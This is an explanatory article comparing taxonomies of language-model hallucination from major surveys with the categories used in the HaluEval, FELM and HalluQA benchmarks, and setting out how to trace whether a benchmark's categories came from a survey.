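# How hallucination survey taxonomies and hallucination benchmarks influenced each other

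## The main ways of classifying hallucinations

Hallucination broadly refers to language model output that sounds plausible but is false, that nobody can verify, or that departs from the material the user supplied, though papers draw the boundary in different places. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the field still had no consensus definition as of October 2026, and most papers measured a single error rate without distinguishing types of hallucination.

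The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it referred to useful techniques such as filling in the missing parts of an image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that its use in the study of text goes back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarization then used a closely related notion for any part of a summary that the source document did not support.

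Most category names for hallucinations come from surveys and benchmarks. A survey reviews published research on a subject. It normally defines terms, proposes or adopts a taxonomy (a set of named and defined categories for sorting cases), and then covers causes, measurements and remedies. Ji and colleagues did this for summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and the generation of text from data tables. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models, or tools that detect hallucinations, on equal terms. Leyang Cui's (2024) summary of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey Cui co-wrote, divides benchmarks into generation benchmarks, which score what the model writes, and discrimination benchmarks, which score whether the model can tell true statements from false ones.

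Three benchmarks from 2023 matter most here. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can recognize hallucination, using 35,000 samples, some sound and some hallucinated. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead tests automatic fact-checkers, using annotators' segment-by-segment labels of ChatGPT answers in five domains. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces HalluQA, a set of 450 Chinese questions that aim to draw out either factual errors or imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because they are common in its training text.

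Benchmark designers also need categories, since they have to decide which errors to put in the test or which labels to give annotators. To find out whether they took these categories from the surveys, we first need to know what the surveys' categories are. The choice of categories also affects how benchmark results can be compared. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that anyone who compares results across hallucination benchmarks is partly comparing definitions.

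Three schemes account for most of the vocabulary. In all three, each category describes how the output relates to a reference, which can be a document, the user's instruction, the model's own earlier words, or the world. Much of the disagreement between the schemes is about which of these references count. The categories leave out whether readers believe the output, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) counts as a limit on the schemes' usefulness.

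### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The oldest of the three comes from summarization. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the source document did not support. They exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. They divided hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations use terms from the document but misrepresent them, while extrinsic hallucinations add something that a reader could not directly infer from the document.

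The running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that Khan had held that office, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the date does not appear in the article.

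Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark up summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four machine summaries and one by a journalist, and three annotators checked every summary. Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of the machine summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. The journalists' summaries, which were the opening sentences of the articles, contained extrinsic material in 73% of cases, more than any system's, because journalists include what they already know. A hallucination in this sense can therefore be true. Maynez and colleagues called information that is true but missing from the document a factual hallucination, and argued that summarizers may use background knowledge if the result is better and still factual. Few of the extrinsic hallucinations from the 2020 systems met that standard, since over 90% of them were wrong.

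The survey by Ji and colleagues extended the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from summarization to other text generation tasks. They said they were following earlier work, and that they wrote the survey because previous surveys had each covered a single task. But they worded the definitions differently from Maynez and colleagues. They define an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if the source gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and the summary gives 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic.

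The two definitions usually give the same answer, but Maynez and colleagues look at where the words came from, while Ji and colleagues look at whether the statement contradicts the source. The article neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier example, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", so under the later definition the error seems to be extrinsic. The reverse also happens. One system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", and Maynez and colleagues list "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name does not occur in the article. But the man's name in the article is Zac, so under the later definition the error looks like a contradiction. Later papers mostly use the wording of Ji and colleagues, so "intrinsic" below means "contradicts the source".

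The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have kept shifting, so readers should check the definitions in each newer paper. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. Its second author, Ziwei Ji, was the first author of the 2022 survey. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of intrinsic hallucination in which a summary says a person was born in 1980 and later says 1975. Neither of the original definitions mentions contradictions within the output.

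### Input-, context- and fact-conflicting hallucination

Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are both defined relative to a source. Ji and colleagues noted that the source differs by task: an article in summarization, a table of figures in data-to-text generation, the conversation history in dialogue, and world knowledge in question answering. The categories are even harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a user who asks a question such as who invented the telephone has supplied no source document.

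This is roughly the reason that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, had for a new scheme. In their view the versatility of large language models had stretched the meaning of hallucination well beyond nonsensical or unfaithful output, and they proposed three categories to cover the wider meaning. The definitions below follow Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*:

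- Input-conflicting hallucination is output that deviates from what the user supplied. In their example, the user asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
- Context-conflicting hallucination is output that conflicts with what the model itself wrote earlier. Asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, a model begins with Adam Silver and a few sentences later is writing about Stern, a previous commissioner.
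- Fact-conflicting hallucination is output that contradicts established world knowledge or that world knowledge cannot verify. A model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

Input-conflicting hallucinations can depart from either the user's instruction or the material the user supplies, and they need not contradict either one. Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji. They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination because the paragraphs never mentioned the temple. Under the 2022 survey's wording, the same answer would be extrinsic, so the distinction between input-conflicting and fact-conflicting hallucinations does not match the one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

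The phrase about verification in the third definition makes all unverifiable content count as hallucination. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think this should exclude unverifiable statements in line with common sense, such as an idea for a research paper, but they include them to have a standard that people can apply. The definition in Cui's summary of January 2024 lacks the phrase and covers only content "not faithful to established world knowledge". Whether later authors treat unverifiable inventions as part of the scheme may therefore depend on which version they had read.

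They also distinguish hallucination from several related faults. A model that answers a question about the capital of France with "The capital of a European country" is being ambiguous. One that gives only two of the four steps for changing a tyre is incomplete, and one that claims not to know the answer to an easy question is under-informative. Most of their survey covers fact-conflicting hallucination, because earlier research had already studied the other two kinds at length. They also chose it because factual errors do more harm in practical use and are harder to identify, as there is no single authoritative source of knowledge to check against.

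### Factuality and faithfulness hallucination

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason for proposing a new classification in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a revision of their November 2023 survey. They argue that categories made for single tasks did not suit open-ended systems, because these systems' errors are mostly factual and because users expect them to follow instructions. Their scheme has two main branches, parts of which divide into two further levels.

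Factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify against them. It has two subtypes:

- Factual contradiction: the output is about something one can check, and it is wrong. Huang and colleagues split this again into entity errors, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and relation errors, such as crediting Edison with inventing the light bulb, which he only improved.
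- Factual fabrication: the output has no established knowledge to stand on. This covers unverifiable claims, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" when the Eiffel Tower went up, and overclaims, such as the statement that people widely recognize the tower as the start of the green architecture movement.

Faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from what the user asked for or supplied, or that contradicts itself. It has three subtypes:

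- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a translation of a question into Spanish, and the model answers the question.
- Context inconsistency: the output is unfaithful to material that the user provided.
- Logical inconsistency: the output contradicts itself, often in reasoning. A model solving 2x + 3 = 11 gets as far as 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Huang and colleagues describe their taxonomy as building on the work of Ji and colleagues, but it uses the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality" differently. In the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, faithfulness meant staying true to the source and was the opposite of hallucination. Factuality meant being true of the world, and a hallucination could be factual or not. Huang and colleagues made a failure of either one a kind of hallucination. The old intrinsic category corresponds fairly well to their context inconsistency. The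 old extrinsic category is divided, with false or unverifiable hallucinations now under factuality and true ones left without an obvious category.

Factuality and faithfulness can conflict when the context contains an error. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context says that Google was founded in 2001. The answer 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the context, while 2001 is faithful but factually wrong. Ji and colleagues would not count 2001 as a hallucination as long as the context is the source, but Huang and colleagues would probably classify it as a factuality hallucination, even though it matches the context.

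*The Map of Misbelief* concludes from the example that the split between faithfulness and factuality mixes up the source of an error (misreading the input, or not knowing something) with the standard for judging it. This seems a little unfair to Huang and colleagues, who define their categories by the standard and discuss causes in a separate part of the survey. The objection applies better to readers who assume the label identifies the cause. Bang and colleagues object instead that both Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues conflated hallucination with factuality by allowing world knowledge as a reference at all, since an answer can be false merely because the world has changed since the model was trained.

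### Two meanings of "context"

The word "context" is easy to misread in these schemes because it has two meanings. In Zhang and colleagues' category of context-conflicting hallucination, it means the model's own earlier output. In Huang and colleagues' category of context inconsistency, it means the material that the user supplied. The two categories do not overlap, despite their similar names. A summary that misstates the user's document is input-conflicting in the first scheme and a context inconsistency in the second. An answer that starts with Silver and ends with Stern is context-conflicting in the first scheme and, if it fits anywhere in the second, a logical inconsistency.

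Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a slightly different account of how the surveys relate in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, where they say that Huang and colleagues formed faithfulness hallucination by merging the input-conflicting and context-conflicting types and adding logical inconsistency. This is right about the branch as a whole, but logical inconsistency does not seem to add much as a subtype, because context-conflicting hallucination already meant self-contradiction. Huang and colleagues do seem to add a separate label for failing to follow an instruction, which Zhang and colleagues had included in the input-conflicting type.

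Later authors have used clearer terms. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucination, has categories called "input context inconsistency" and "internal inconsistency", which make clear what the output is inconsistent with. The confusion also extends to how examples are classified. Cossio lists the switch from Silver to Stern among nonsensical responses, meaning output irrelevant to the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues called it context-conflicting.

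### One document and three summaries

An example that Huang and colleagues use for context inconsistency can serve to compare all three schemes. It is a short document on the Nile. According to it, the river rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and flows north through several countries to the Mediterranean. Suppose that a user asks for a summary, and that three models return these:

- "The Nile flows from the Mediterranean to the Great Lakes region of central Africa."
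- "The Nile flows from the Great Lakes region past Cairo to the Mediterranean."
- "The Nile flows from the Great Lakes region past Nairobi to the Mediterranean."

The first contradicts the document by reversing the river's direction. The mention of Cairo is true but not in the document. The mention of Nairobi is neither in the document nor true, because Nairobi is not on the Nile.

| Summary | Intrinsic / extrinsic | Input-, context- or fact-conflicting | Factuality / faithfulness | Do the schemes agree? |
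|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed river | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting; also fact-conflicting | Context inconsistency; also factual contradiction | Yes, on the clash with the document |
| Cairo | Extrinsic | No clear place; input-conflicting if additions count | No clear place; context inconsistency if additions count | No |
| Nairobi | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting; also input-conflicting if additions count | Factual contradiction; also context inconsistency if additions count | Only the two newer schemes |

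Even the reversed river, the easy case, fits two labels in each of the two newer schemes. The summary departs from both the document and the facts, and the definitions include no rule for which departure takes precedence. Huang and colleagues label their own Nile example a context inconsistency without explaining the choice. That is sensible when there is a document to check against, but an annotator thinking about geography could equally have chosen factual contradiction.

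The Cairo and Nairobi examples show the deeper disagreement. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction classifies both as extrinsic because neither city appears in the document. Separating them requires a further check against the world, and the label "factual hallucination" was meant to mark that difference. The newer schemes check factual claims against the world first, so they classify Nairobi as a factual error, but they leave unclear what, if anything, is wrong with Cairo.

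Some examples suggest that both newer schemes also count an unsupported addition as a fault. The Steve Jobs case suggests this for the input-conflicting category. In discussing social bias, Huang and colleagues describe a model that assumes a nurse is female when the user's text leaves the gender open. They call this a context inconsistency, although the assumption doesn't contradict the text. Going by these examples, Cairo is a hallucination in all three schemes, but under the usual meanings of "conflicting" and "inconsistency" it is one only in the oldest. The difference matters a good deal for a summarization benchmark, because even journalists often add unsupported details.

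Even whether an error contradicts the source or adds to it can be unclear. The faulty summary that Huang and colleagues give for this document has the Nile rising in "the mountain ranges of central Africa", and they count this as contradicting the document, which names the Great Lakes region. Cossio has nearly the same example but shortens the document to say only that the Nile originates in central Africa, and describes the mountain ranges as incorrect details that the model added. The shortened document doesn't mention the lakes, so the mountains contradict nothing in it. For the full document, the oldest definition may well support Cossio's label, since the mountains, like the name Nigel, appear nowhere in the source, while the wording of the 2022 survey favours Huang and colleagues' label. An annotator given only the category names could defend either one.

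## How to tell whether a taxonomy came before a benchmark

A survey and a benchmark can share category names for several reasons. The benchmark's designers may have read the survey, both groups may have read the same older paper, or each group may have looked at similar errors and picked the obvious words for them. Somebody may also have attached the survey's names to a benchmark that was already finished. Four checks, in this order, usually narrow the possibilities down:

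1. Compare the dates on which the survey and the benchmark first became public.
2. Find the source that the benchmark's designers cite at the sentence that introduces their categories.
3. Find where the categories enter the work: the choice of items, the generation prompts, the annotation guidelines, the released labels or the reported scores.
4. Look for an older source that both groups could have drawn on.

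Publication dates are the first thing to check because they are quick to look up and can rule a survey out. If a survey appeared after a benchmark, the benchmark's designers can't have taken their categories from it unless they saw an unpublished draft.

### Compare first public versions

Researchers in this field usually post a paper on arXiv, a preprint server, months before a journal or conference publishes it. The paper's arXiv page lists the date of each version. The date of the first version is the one to compare, because other researchers could use the paper from then on.

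| Work | Type | First public version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Survey | 8 February 2022 | *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2023 |
| Li and colleagues, HaluEval | Benchmark | 19 May 2023 | EMNLP conference, December 2023 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Survey | 3 September 2023 | Revised 24 September 2023 and 14 September 2025; *Computational Linguistics*, 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues, FELM | Benchmark | 1 October 2023 | Revised 28 November 2023; NeurIPS conference, December 2023 |
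| Cheng and colleagues, HalluQA | Benchmark | 5 October 2023 | Preprint, marked "work in progress" |
| Huang and colleagues | Survey | 9 November 2023 | Revised 19 November 2024; accepted by *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* |

If we compare first versions, only the 2022 survey came out before HaluEval, by 15 months. The survey by Zhang and colleagues came out 107 days after HaluEval but 28 days before FELM and 32 days before HalluQA, so based on dates alone, it could have been a source for those two. The survey by Huang and colleagues came out after all three benchmarks.

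Four weeks is very little time to build a benchmark, though. For FELM, Chen and colleagues divided ChatGPT's answers into more than 4,000 segments. Two expert annotators worked through every answer, and they needed the list of error types to do it. It seems unlikely that all of this happened in September 2023.

The creation date of a team's code repository can help in close cases. Chen and colleagues created FELM's GitHub repository on 7 June 2023, 88 days before the survey by Zhang and colleagues appeared. This suggests that the project was under way by June, but the error types may not have existed yet, since a new repository can be empty. The dated history of the file that defines the categories would be better evidence, if the designers have published it.

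A paper's contents can also help to date the work behind it. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, so they cannot have run that part of their evaluation before then. They also cite the technical report on Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model. That report appeared on arXiv in September 2023, after Zhang and colleagues had posted their survey there earlier that month. Cheng and colleagues were therefore still working on their text when the survey was public, and could in principle have read it.

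### The version trap

Using the later dates changes the order of the six works. The conference version of HaluEval is from December 2023, when all three surveys were already public as preprints. A reader comparing that version with the preprints would conclude that HaluEval's designers could have used any of the three. Journal dates can mislead in the opposite direction, since they put the survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, about two years after the benchmarks. Reference lists often give only the later date. HaluEval's list, for example, gives 2023 as the publication year of the 2022 survey.

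A more serious problem is that authors revise what their papers contain. A category in the final text may be missing from the first version, and then the first version's date is no evidence about that category. All three surveys changed after their first release:

- In the current abstract of the 2022 survey, the authors announce two parts and then list three, the third being on hallucination in large language models. The mismatch suggests that they added this part later. A benchmark from the survey's first year probably could not have drawn on it.
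- Zhang and colleagues posted their latest revision two years after the first version. Because the phrase about unverifiable claims is in the journal text but not in Cui's summary, the designers of a benchmark from early 2024 that counts such claims may have got the idea elsewhere.
- In an earlier abstract, Huang and colleagues described hallucination as content "inconsistent with real-world facts or user inputs". In the abstract that Huang and colleagues posted in November 2024, it is "plausible yet nonfactual content", with no mention of user input. Anyone who wants to trace their finer subtypes, such as entity errors and relation errors, should look for them in the November 2023 text before assuming that they date from then.

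Benchmarks also change between versions. HaluEval's first version was titled HELMA, so a search for the later name can miss it. Li and colleagues also changed their figure for how often ChatGPT hallucinated. In an early preprint, they reported about 11.4% of user queries, although they also counted 616 hallucinated responses out of 5,000, which is 12.3%. In the conference abstract, they reported 19.5%. The categories were more stable. All ten patterns they used to generate hallucinated samples were already in the first version, so the May 2023 date applies to them.

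FELM's revised paper appears to contain remnants of an earlier draft. Chen and colleagues give 817 responses and 3,948 segments in the text, but 847 and 4,425 in the table of statistics. Discrepancies like this are a sign that the authors changed something between versions and that the categories may need checking as well.

The safest procedure is to search both the first version and the final text for the category names and then for the definitions, since authors sometimes keep a name but reword its definition. If only the final text is available, the category's date is that text's date.

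### Find the citation at the categories

If the dates allow a survey as a possible source, the next thing to check is the sentence where the benchmark's designers introduce their categories. Citations in a benchmark paper's introduction are a poor guide to where its categories came from. In the introduction to HaluEval, Li and colleagues cite the 2022 survey and two other papers only to support the general point that language models hallucinate. Where they set out their categories, they cite three different papers, each about a single task.

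A benchmark can contain more than one set of categories, and each set needs its own check. HaluEval's human annotators judged whether a response was unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant. The paper cites no source for these three terms.

The wording around a citation also matters. Authors who write "following" or "we adopt" are saying where they got something, while those who write "similar to" are only noting a resemblance. Even "following" may apply to less of the work than it seems to. Cheng and colleagues say they follow TruthfulQA, a 2022 English benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, in deciding what counts as a hallucinated answer. This doesn't establish where they got their division into imitative falsehoods and factual errors. To find that out, one has to read how they collected the questions.

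Sometimes a benchmark paper cites no source for its categories. In FELM, Chen and colleagues state only that they predefined four error types "to make it easier to identify the errors". This doesn't show where the types came from, so the remaining two checks matter more.

### Find where the categories enter the benchmark

Categories can shape a benchmark from the start, or designers can add them when the test is nearly finished. Knowing which happened helps to date them, because a category that determined which items went into the test must be older than the items. There are five places to look:

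- The choice of items. HalluQA's two types decided how its designers collected questions. They wrote the 244 misleading questions themselves, and ten graduate interns drafted the knowledge questions, of which 206 survived. The division must have existed before the questions did.
- The prompts that generate items. To produce HaluEval's false answers, the designers gave ChatGPT a prompt that described several patterns of hallucination, and ChatGPT picked one at random each time. The patterns are therefore older than the samples.
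- The annotation guidelines. FELM's annotators assigned one of four error types to each faulty segment. ChatGPT had already written the answers, so the types had no effect on which errors the benchmark contains, but they had to exist by the time of annotation.
- The released labels. FELM's data files have a field for the error type, with values such as "knowledge_error". A field like this is easy to add late, so it shows only that the category existed when the designers released that version of the data.
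- The reported scores. FELM's main results are broken down by domain, such as mathematics or world knowledge, and do not depend on the error types. Cheng and colleagues do report separate results for HalluQA's misleading and knowledge questions.

A simple test is to ask whether the benchmark would be different without its categories. HalluQA would have different questions without its two types, whereas FELM without its error types would have the same answers, judgements of which segments are wrong and main scores. If a benchmark's designers used a survey's terms only to label a column in the results table, the survey influenced how they described the benchmark but probably not how they built it.

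### Look for a common ancestor

Surveys collect terms that are already in use, so a survey and a benchmark may share a term only because both drew on the same older literature. For example, "intrinsic" appears in both the 2022 survey and HaluEval's patterns for summarization, but Maynez and colleagues had already used it for summaries in 2020. The shared word alone cannot show that HaluEval's designers took it from the survey.

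A reader can look for a shared source by tracing citations back from the category definitions in the survey and the benchmark until they meet or run out. Definitions are more informative than names because papers can use the same name with different meanings. For example, a benchmark that uses the 2020 meaning of "intrinsic" probably did not get it from a survey that uses the 2022 meaning.

Unusual details are even better evidence. Scholars who compare manuscripts use shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Similarly, Cossio's example of an answer that drifts from Adam Silver to Stern would point to the survey by Zhang and colleagues even without a citation, whereas two papers could both list "factual errors" without sharing a source.

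### Four possible verdicts

The checks lead to one of four verdicts on a set of categories:

- Adopted from a survey. The survey's first version came earlier and already contained the categories, the benchmark's designers cite it where they introduce them, and the categories affect how they built or scored the test.
- Drawn from a shared earlier source. The survey and the benchmark both go back to an older paper. HaluEval, whose designers took their patterns from studies of single tasks, comes closest to this among the three benchmarks of 2023.
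- Devised independently. The designers worked out the categories from errors they had seen or from the needs of their test, without taking them from a survey. FELM and HalluQA mostly belong here, although HalluQA's designers also relied on TruthfulQA.
- Applied afterward. Somebody other than the designers sorted a finished benchmark into a survey's categories.

The last of these is easy to overlook because a reader who finds the benchmark through the survey sees the label and the benchmark together. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, reproduces the reading list that accompanies the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The list's section on context-conflicting hallucination includes a hallucination-detection benchmark from May 2022, more than a year before the survey appeared. Those who applied the label noted beside the entry that the benchmark is "not only limited to context-conflicting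 type", so even they saw the fit as imperfect.

"Devised independently" is the hardest verdict to establish because it depends on finding no sign of borrowing. The evidence for it is stronger when the designers explain where their categories came from, as Cheng and colleagues do for their misleading questions, than when they simply cite no one.

### Why an earlier date does not prove influence

A work could have influenced another that was published later. If the later work cites the earlier one, its authors knew of it, or at least wanted to mention it, but authors cite for many reasons. Researchers who study citations classify them by function, such as giving background, crediting the source of a method, or making a comparison. Only some of these functions involve taking a category from the cited work.

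The 2023 benchmarks cite earlier work as background, for contrast, or as a source of something they use, and a citation count would treat all three alike. HaluEval cites the 2022 survey as background. Chen and colleagues cite HaluEval mainly for contrast, because it deliberately induced ChatGPT to make errors and they wanted errors that ChatGPT made in realistic use. Cheng and colleagues cite TruthfulQA as the source of their criterion.

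Even together, an earlier date, a citation and a shared label may not be enough to show borrowing. HaluEval's annotators looked for "irrelevant" content, and "irrelevant" is also one of FELM's four error types. HaluEval came out more than four months earlier, and FELM discusses it. FELM may have borrowed the term, but it is also the ordinary word for an answer that misses the question, and two teams could easily have chosen it separately. FELM's "fooled error", which covers answers that miss a falsehood or a joke in the prompt, is much more distinctive, so finding it in a later benchmark would be fairly good evidence of borrowing.

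A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about earlier work. FELM does not cite FacTool, a fact-checking system posted in July 2023, although four of FELM's seven authors had co-written it.

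## HaluEval: categories from studies of single tasks

HaluEval is the easiest of the three 2023 benchmarks to trace because Li and colleagues cite a paper for each group of categories. They used ten "hallucination patterns", short descriptions of types of error, to tell ChatGPT what kind of false text to write. The four patterns for question answering come from *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Answering Questions Faithfully?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023). The three for dialogue come from *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023), and the three for summarization come from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021).

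| Task | Pattern | What ChatGPT had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Factualness | Contradict the supplied knowledge, inventing information if need be |
| Question answering | Comprehension | Misunderstand the question |
| Question answering | Specificity | Answer too generally or too specifically |
| Question answering | Inference | Reason wrongly from the supplied knowledge |
| Dialogue | Extrinsic-soft | Replace the true entity (a person, film, place and so on) with a very similar one |
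| Dialogue | Extrinsic-hard | Replace it with a dissimilar one |
| Dialogue | Extrinsic-grouped | Replace it with a dissimilar one of a different type |
| Summarization | Factual | Add something true that a reader cannot infer from the document |
| Summarization | Non-factual | Add something false |
| Summarization | Intrinsic | Contradict the document |

For each task, Li and colleagues cite a paper and reuse an example from it: a comparison of two canals, a wrong director for *The Dark Knight*, and a chameleon in a Cardiff park. The citations and reused examples leave little doubt about where the patterns came from. But the three papers arrived at their categories in different ways, and several categories changed meaning when HaluEval adopted them.

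### Question answering: why the model failed

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model got 79 wrong. The researchers read these failures and sorted them by cause into 31 factualness errors, 18 inference errors, 16 comprehension errors and 14 specificity errors.

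A factualness error meant that the model lacked a fact it needed. For example, GPT-3.5 answered that the New Orleans Outfall Canals and the Augusta Canal have different lengths, 3.6 and 7 miles, when the correct answer was that they are the same length. An inference error meant that the model had the facts but reasoned incorrectly from them. One answer gave the band Muse three members and The Raconteurs four, but concluded that Muse has more. Comprehension errors mostly involved ambiguous or ungrammatical questions. Zheng and colleagues' example of a specificity error is the answer "author" to a question about the profession that Kōbō Abe and Agatha Christie shared, where the expected answer was "playwright".

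They also tested whether the causes behaved differently. When they supplied the relevant evidence with the question, wrong answers fell from 79 to 15. Factualness errors disappeared, but inference errors fell only from 18 to 11, as one would expect if the two categories have different causes.

HaluEval turned these causes into instructions for ChatGPT. It gave ChatGPT the right answer and asked for a false one, so the errors did not come from a missing fact or failed reasoning. The categories could then describe only the form of the false answer, and the form of a short answer often doesn't show which category it belongs to. For example, one published item asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party", which could be a factualness, inference or comprehension error.

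A different problem with the specificity pattern is that an answer can be too general and still be true. "Author" is too general an answer, but Agatha Christie was an author. In their later survey, Zhang and colleagues treated vague answers as a separate fault from hallucination. Li and colleagues did tell ChatGPT that every answer had to be factually incorrect, so perhaps few true answers were included.

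### Dialogue: subdividing "extrinsic"

Das and colleagues studied chatbots that draw on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a "directed by" link from *The Dark Knight* to Christopher Nolan. They took the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination from Maynez and colleagues and from a 2021 dialogue study by Dziri and colleagues, and expanded it to eight categories. Three are extrinsic, three are intrinsic, and two cover errors that follow from earlier hallucinations in the same conversation.

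Their instructions to annotators explain the extrinsic categories using the question of who directed *The Dark Knight*. "Steven Spielberg" is extrinsic-soft, because he resembles the correct answer, Christopher Nolan. "Joe Biden" is extrinsic-hard, because he is also a person but otherwise nothing like Nolan. "Warner Bros." is extrinsic-grouped, because a company is a different type of entity from a person but belongs to the same predefined group.

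Das and colleagues then checked how often the categories occurred. They collected 800 responses from a chatbot based on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, which generated them with four methods of choosing words. Crowdworkers labeled the errors, and Das and colleagues threw out 21% of the submissions as poor. On the rest, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.74 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Depending on the method, 21% to 37% of the responses contained a hallucination, and extrinsic-soft was the most common type with every method.

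Li and colleagues kept the three extrinsic categories and dropped the other five. This was a reasonable choice, since the three account for about 73% of hallucinated responses by the averages that Das and colleagues report. The three were also convenient, because Das and colleagues had already used their categories to produce false responses, with a search engine picking the most or least similar entity as the replacement. Li and colleagues used the same collection of conversations, OpenDialKG, but had ChatGPT make the replacements.

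The definitions became looser, though. Das and colleagues require a grouped replacement to come from a fixed group. People are grouped with organizations and with political or religious groups, while places are grouped with other places. HaluEval allows a replacement of any different type, so "France" could replace "Nolan".

Li and colleagues also left out the condition that made these categories extrinsic, which is that the nearby part of the knowledge graph must not support the new entity. The knowledge they supply in their example includes the fact that Nolan wrote the screenplay with his brother Jonathan. If ChatGPT had named Jonathan as the director, it would have followed the extrinsic-soft instruction, but the error would probably be intrinsic under the definitions of Das and colleagues, since the supplied knowledge contains his name.

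### Summarization: true and false additions

Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 BBC article summaries generated by BART, a model from 2019, and classified each one. An entity was not hallucinated if a reader could infer it from the article. Otherwise, they looked it up and labelled it a factual hallucination if it was true, and a non-factual one if it was false or they could find nothing either way. They used a separate label, intrinsic, for entities that came from the article but that the summary misused. One summary wrongly placed a collapsed power station in Swansea, which was the home town of a man who died at the station.

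The result was 441 factual, 421 non-factual and only 55 intrinsic hallucinations. Cao and colleagues left the intrinsic ones out of their experiments. They mainly argued that factual hallucinations are not always a fault and can help the reader. For example, when an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", a summary can usefully call him European Commission President.

Li and colleagues therefore took a category that Cao and colleagues had defended and made it something for models to detect. As a result, their prompt contradicts itself. They first tell ChatGPT to write a summary that is plausible but "factually incorrect", but the first method they offer is to write one "which is factual" but goes beyond the document.

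The example for this method is also odd. The document describes a chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park and doesn't mention Cardiff. The hallucinated summary says that the chameleon was in a Cardiff park, which is true, and Cao and colleagues had marked "Cardiff" as a factual hallucination. But the summary that Li and colleagues present as right says that it was in Cardiff Bay, which isn't in the document either, so both summaries contain a hallucination by their own criterion. Li and colleagues also show the hallucinated summary to models as an example in the test itself, with "Yes" as the correct verdict. Other right summaries in HaluEval may have the same problem, since they come from a collection of news summaries, and the journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined often contained details missing from the articles.

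### What the 2022 survey contributed

Li and colleagues cite the survey by Ji and colleagues only for the general problem, not for the patterns, but the survey may still have influenced how they defined hallucination. The sentence that cites it also describes hallucinated content as either conflicting with the source or impossible to verify against available knowledge. This is close to the survey's division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, except that Li and colleagues check for support in knowledge resources generally rather than in the source.

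The definitions of the dialogue patterns suggest a source other than the survey. In the *Dark Knight* example, "Steven Spielberg" is an intrinsic hallucination by the survey's definition because it contradicts the supplied knowledge, according to which Nolan directed the film. HaluEval classifies it as extrinsic-soft. This fits the older sense of "extrinsic" used by Maynez and colleagues, because Spielberg's name came from outside the supplied knowledge.

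The source of the summarization patterns is a little less clear. Cao and colleagues defined an intrinsic hallucination as a misuse of information from the document, whereas Li and colleagues tell ChatGPT to write a summary that contradicts the document, which matches the survey's wording. Li and colleagues may have had the survey in mind, but "contradiction" is also the most natural way to explain the idea in a prompt.

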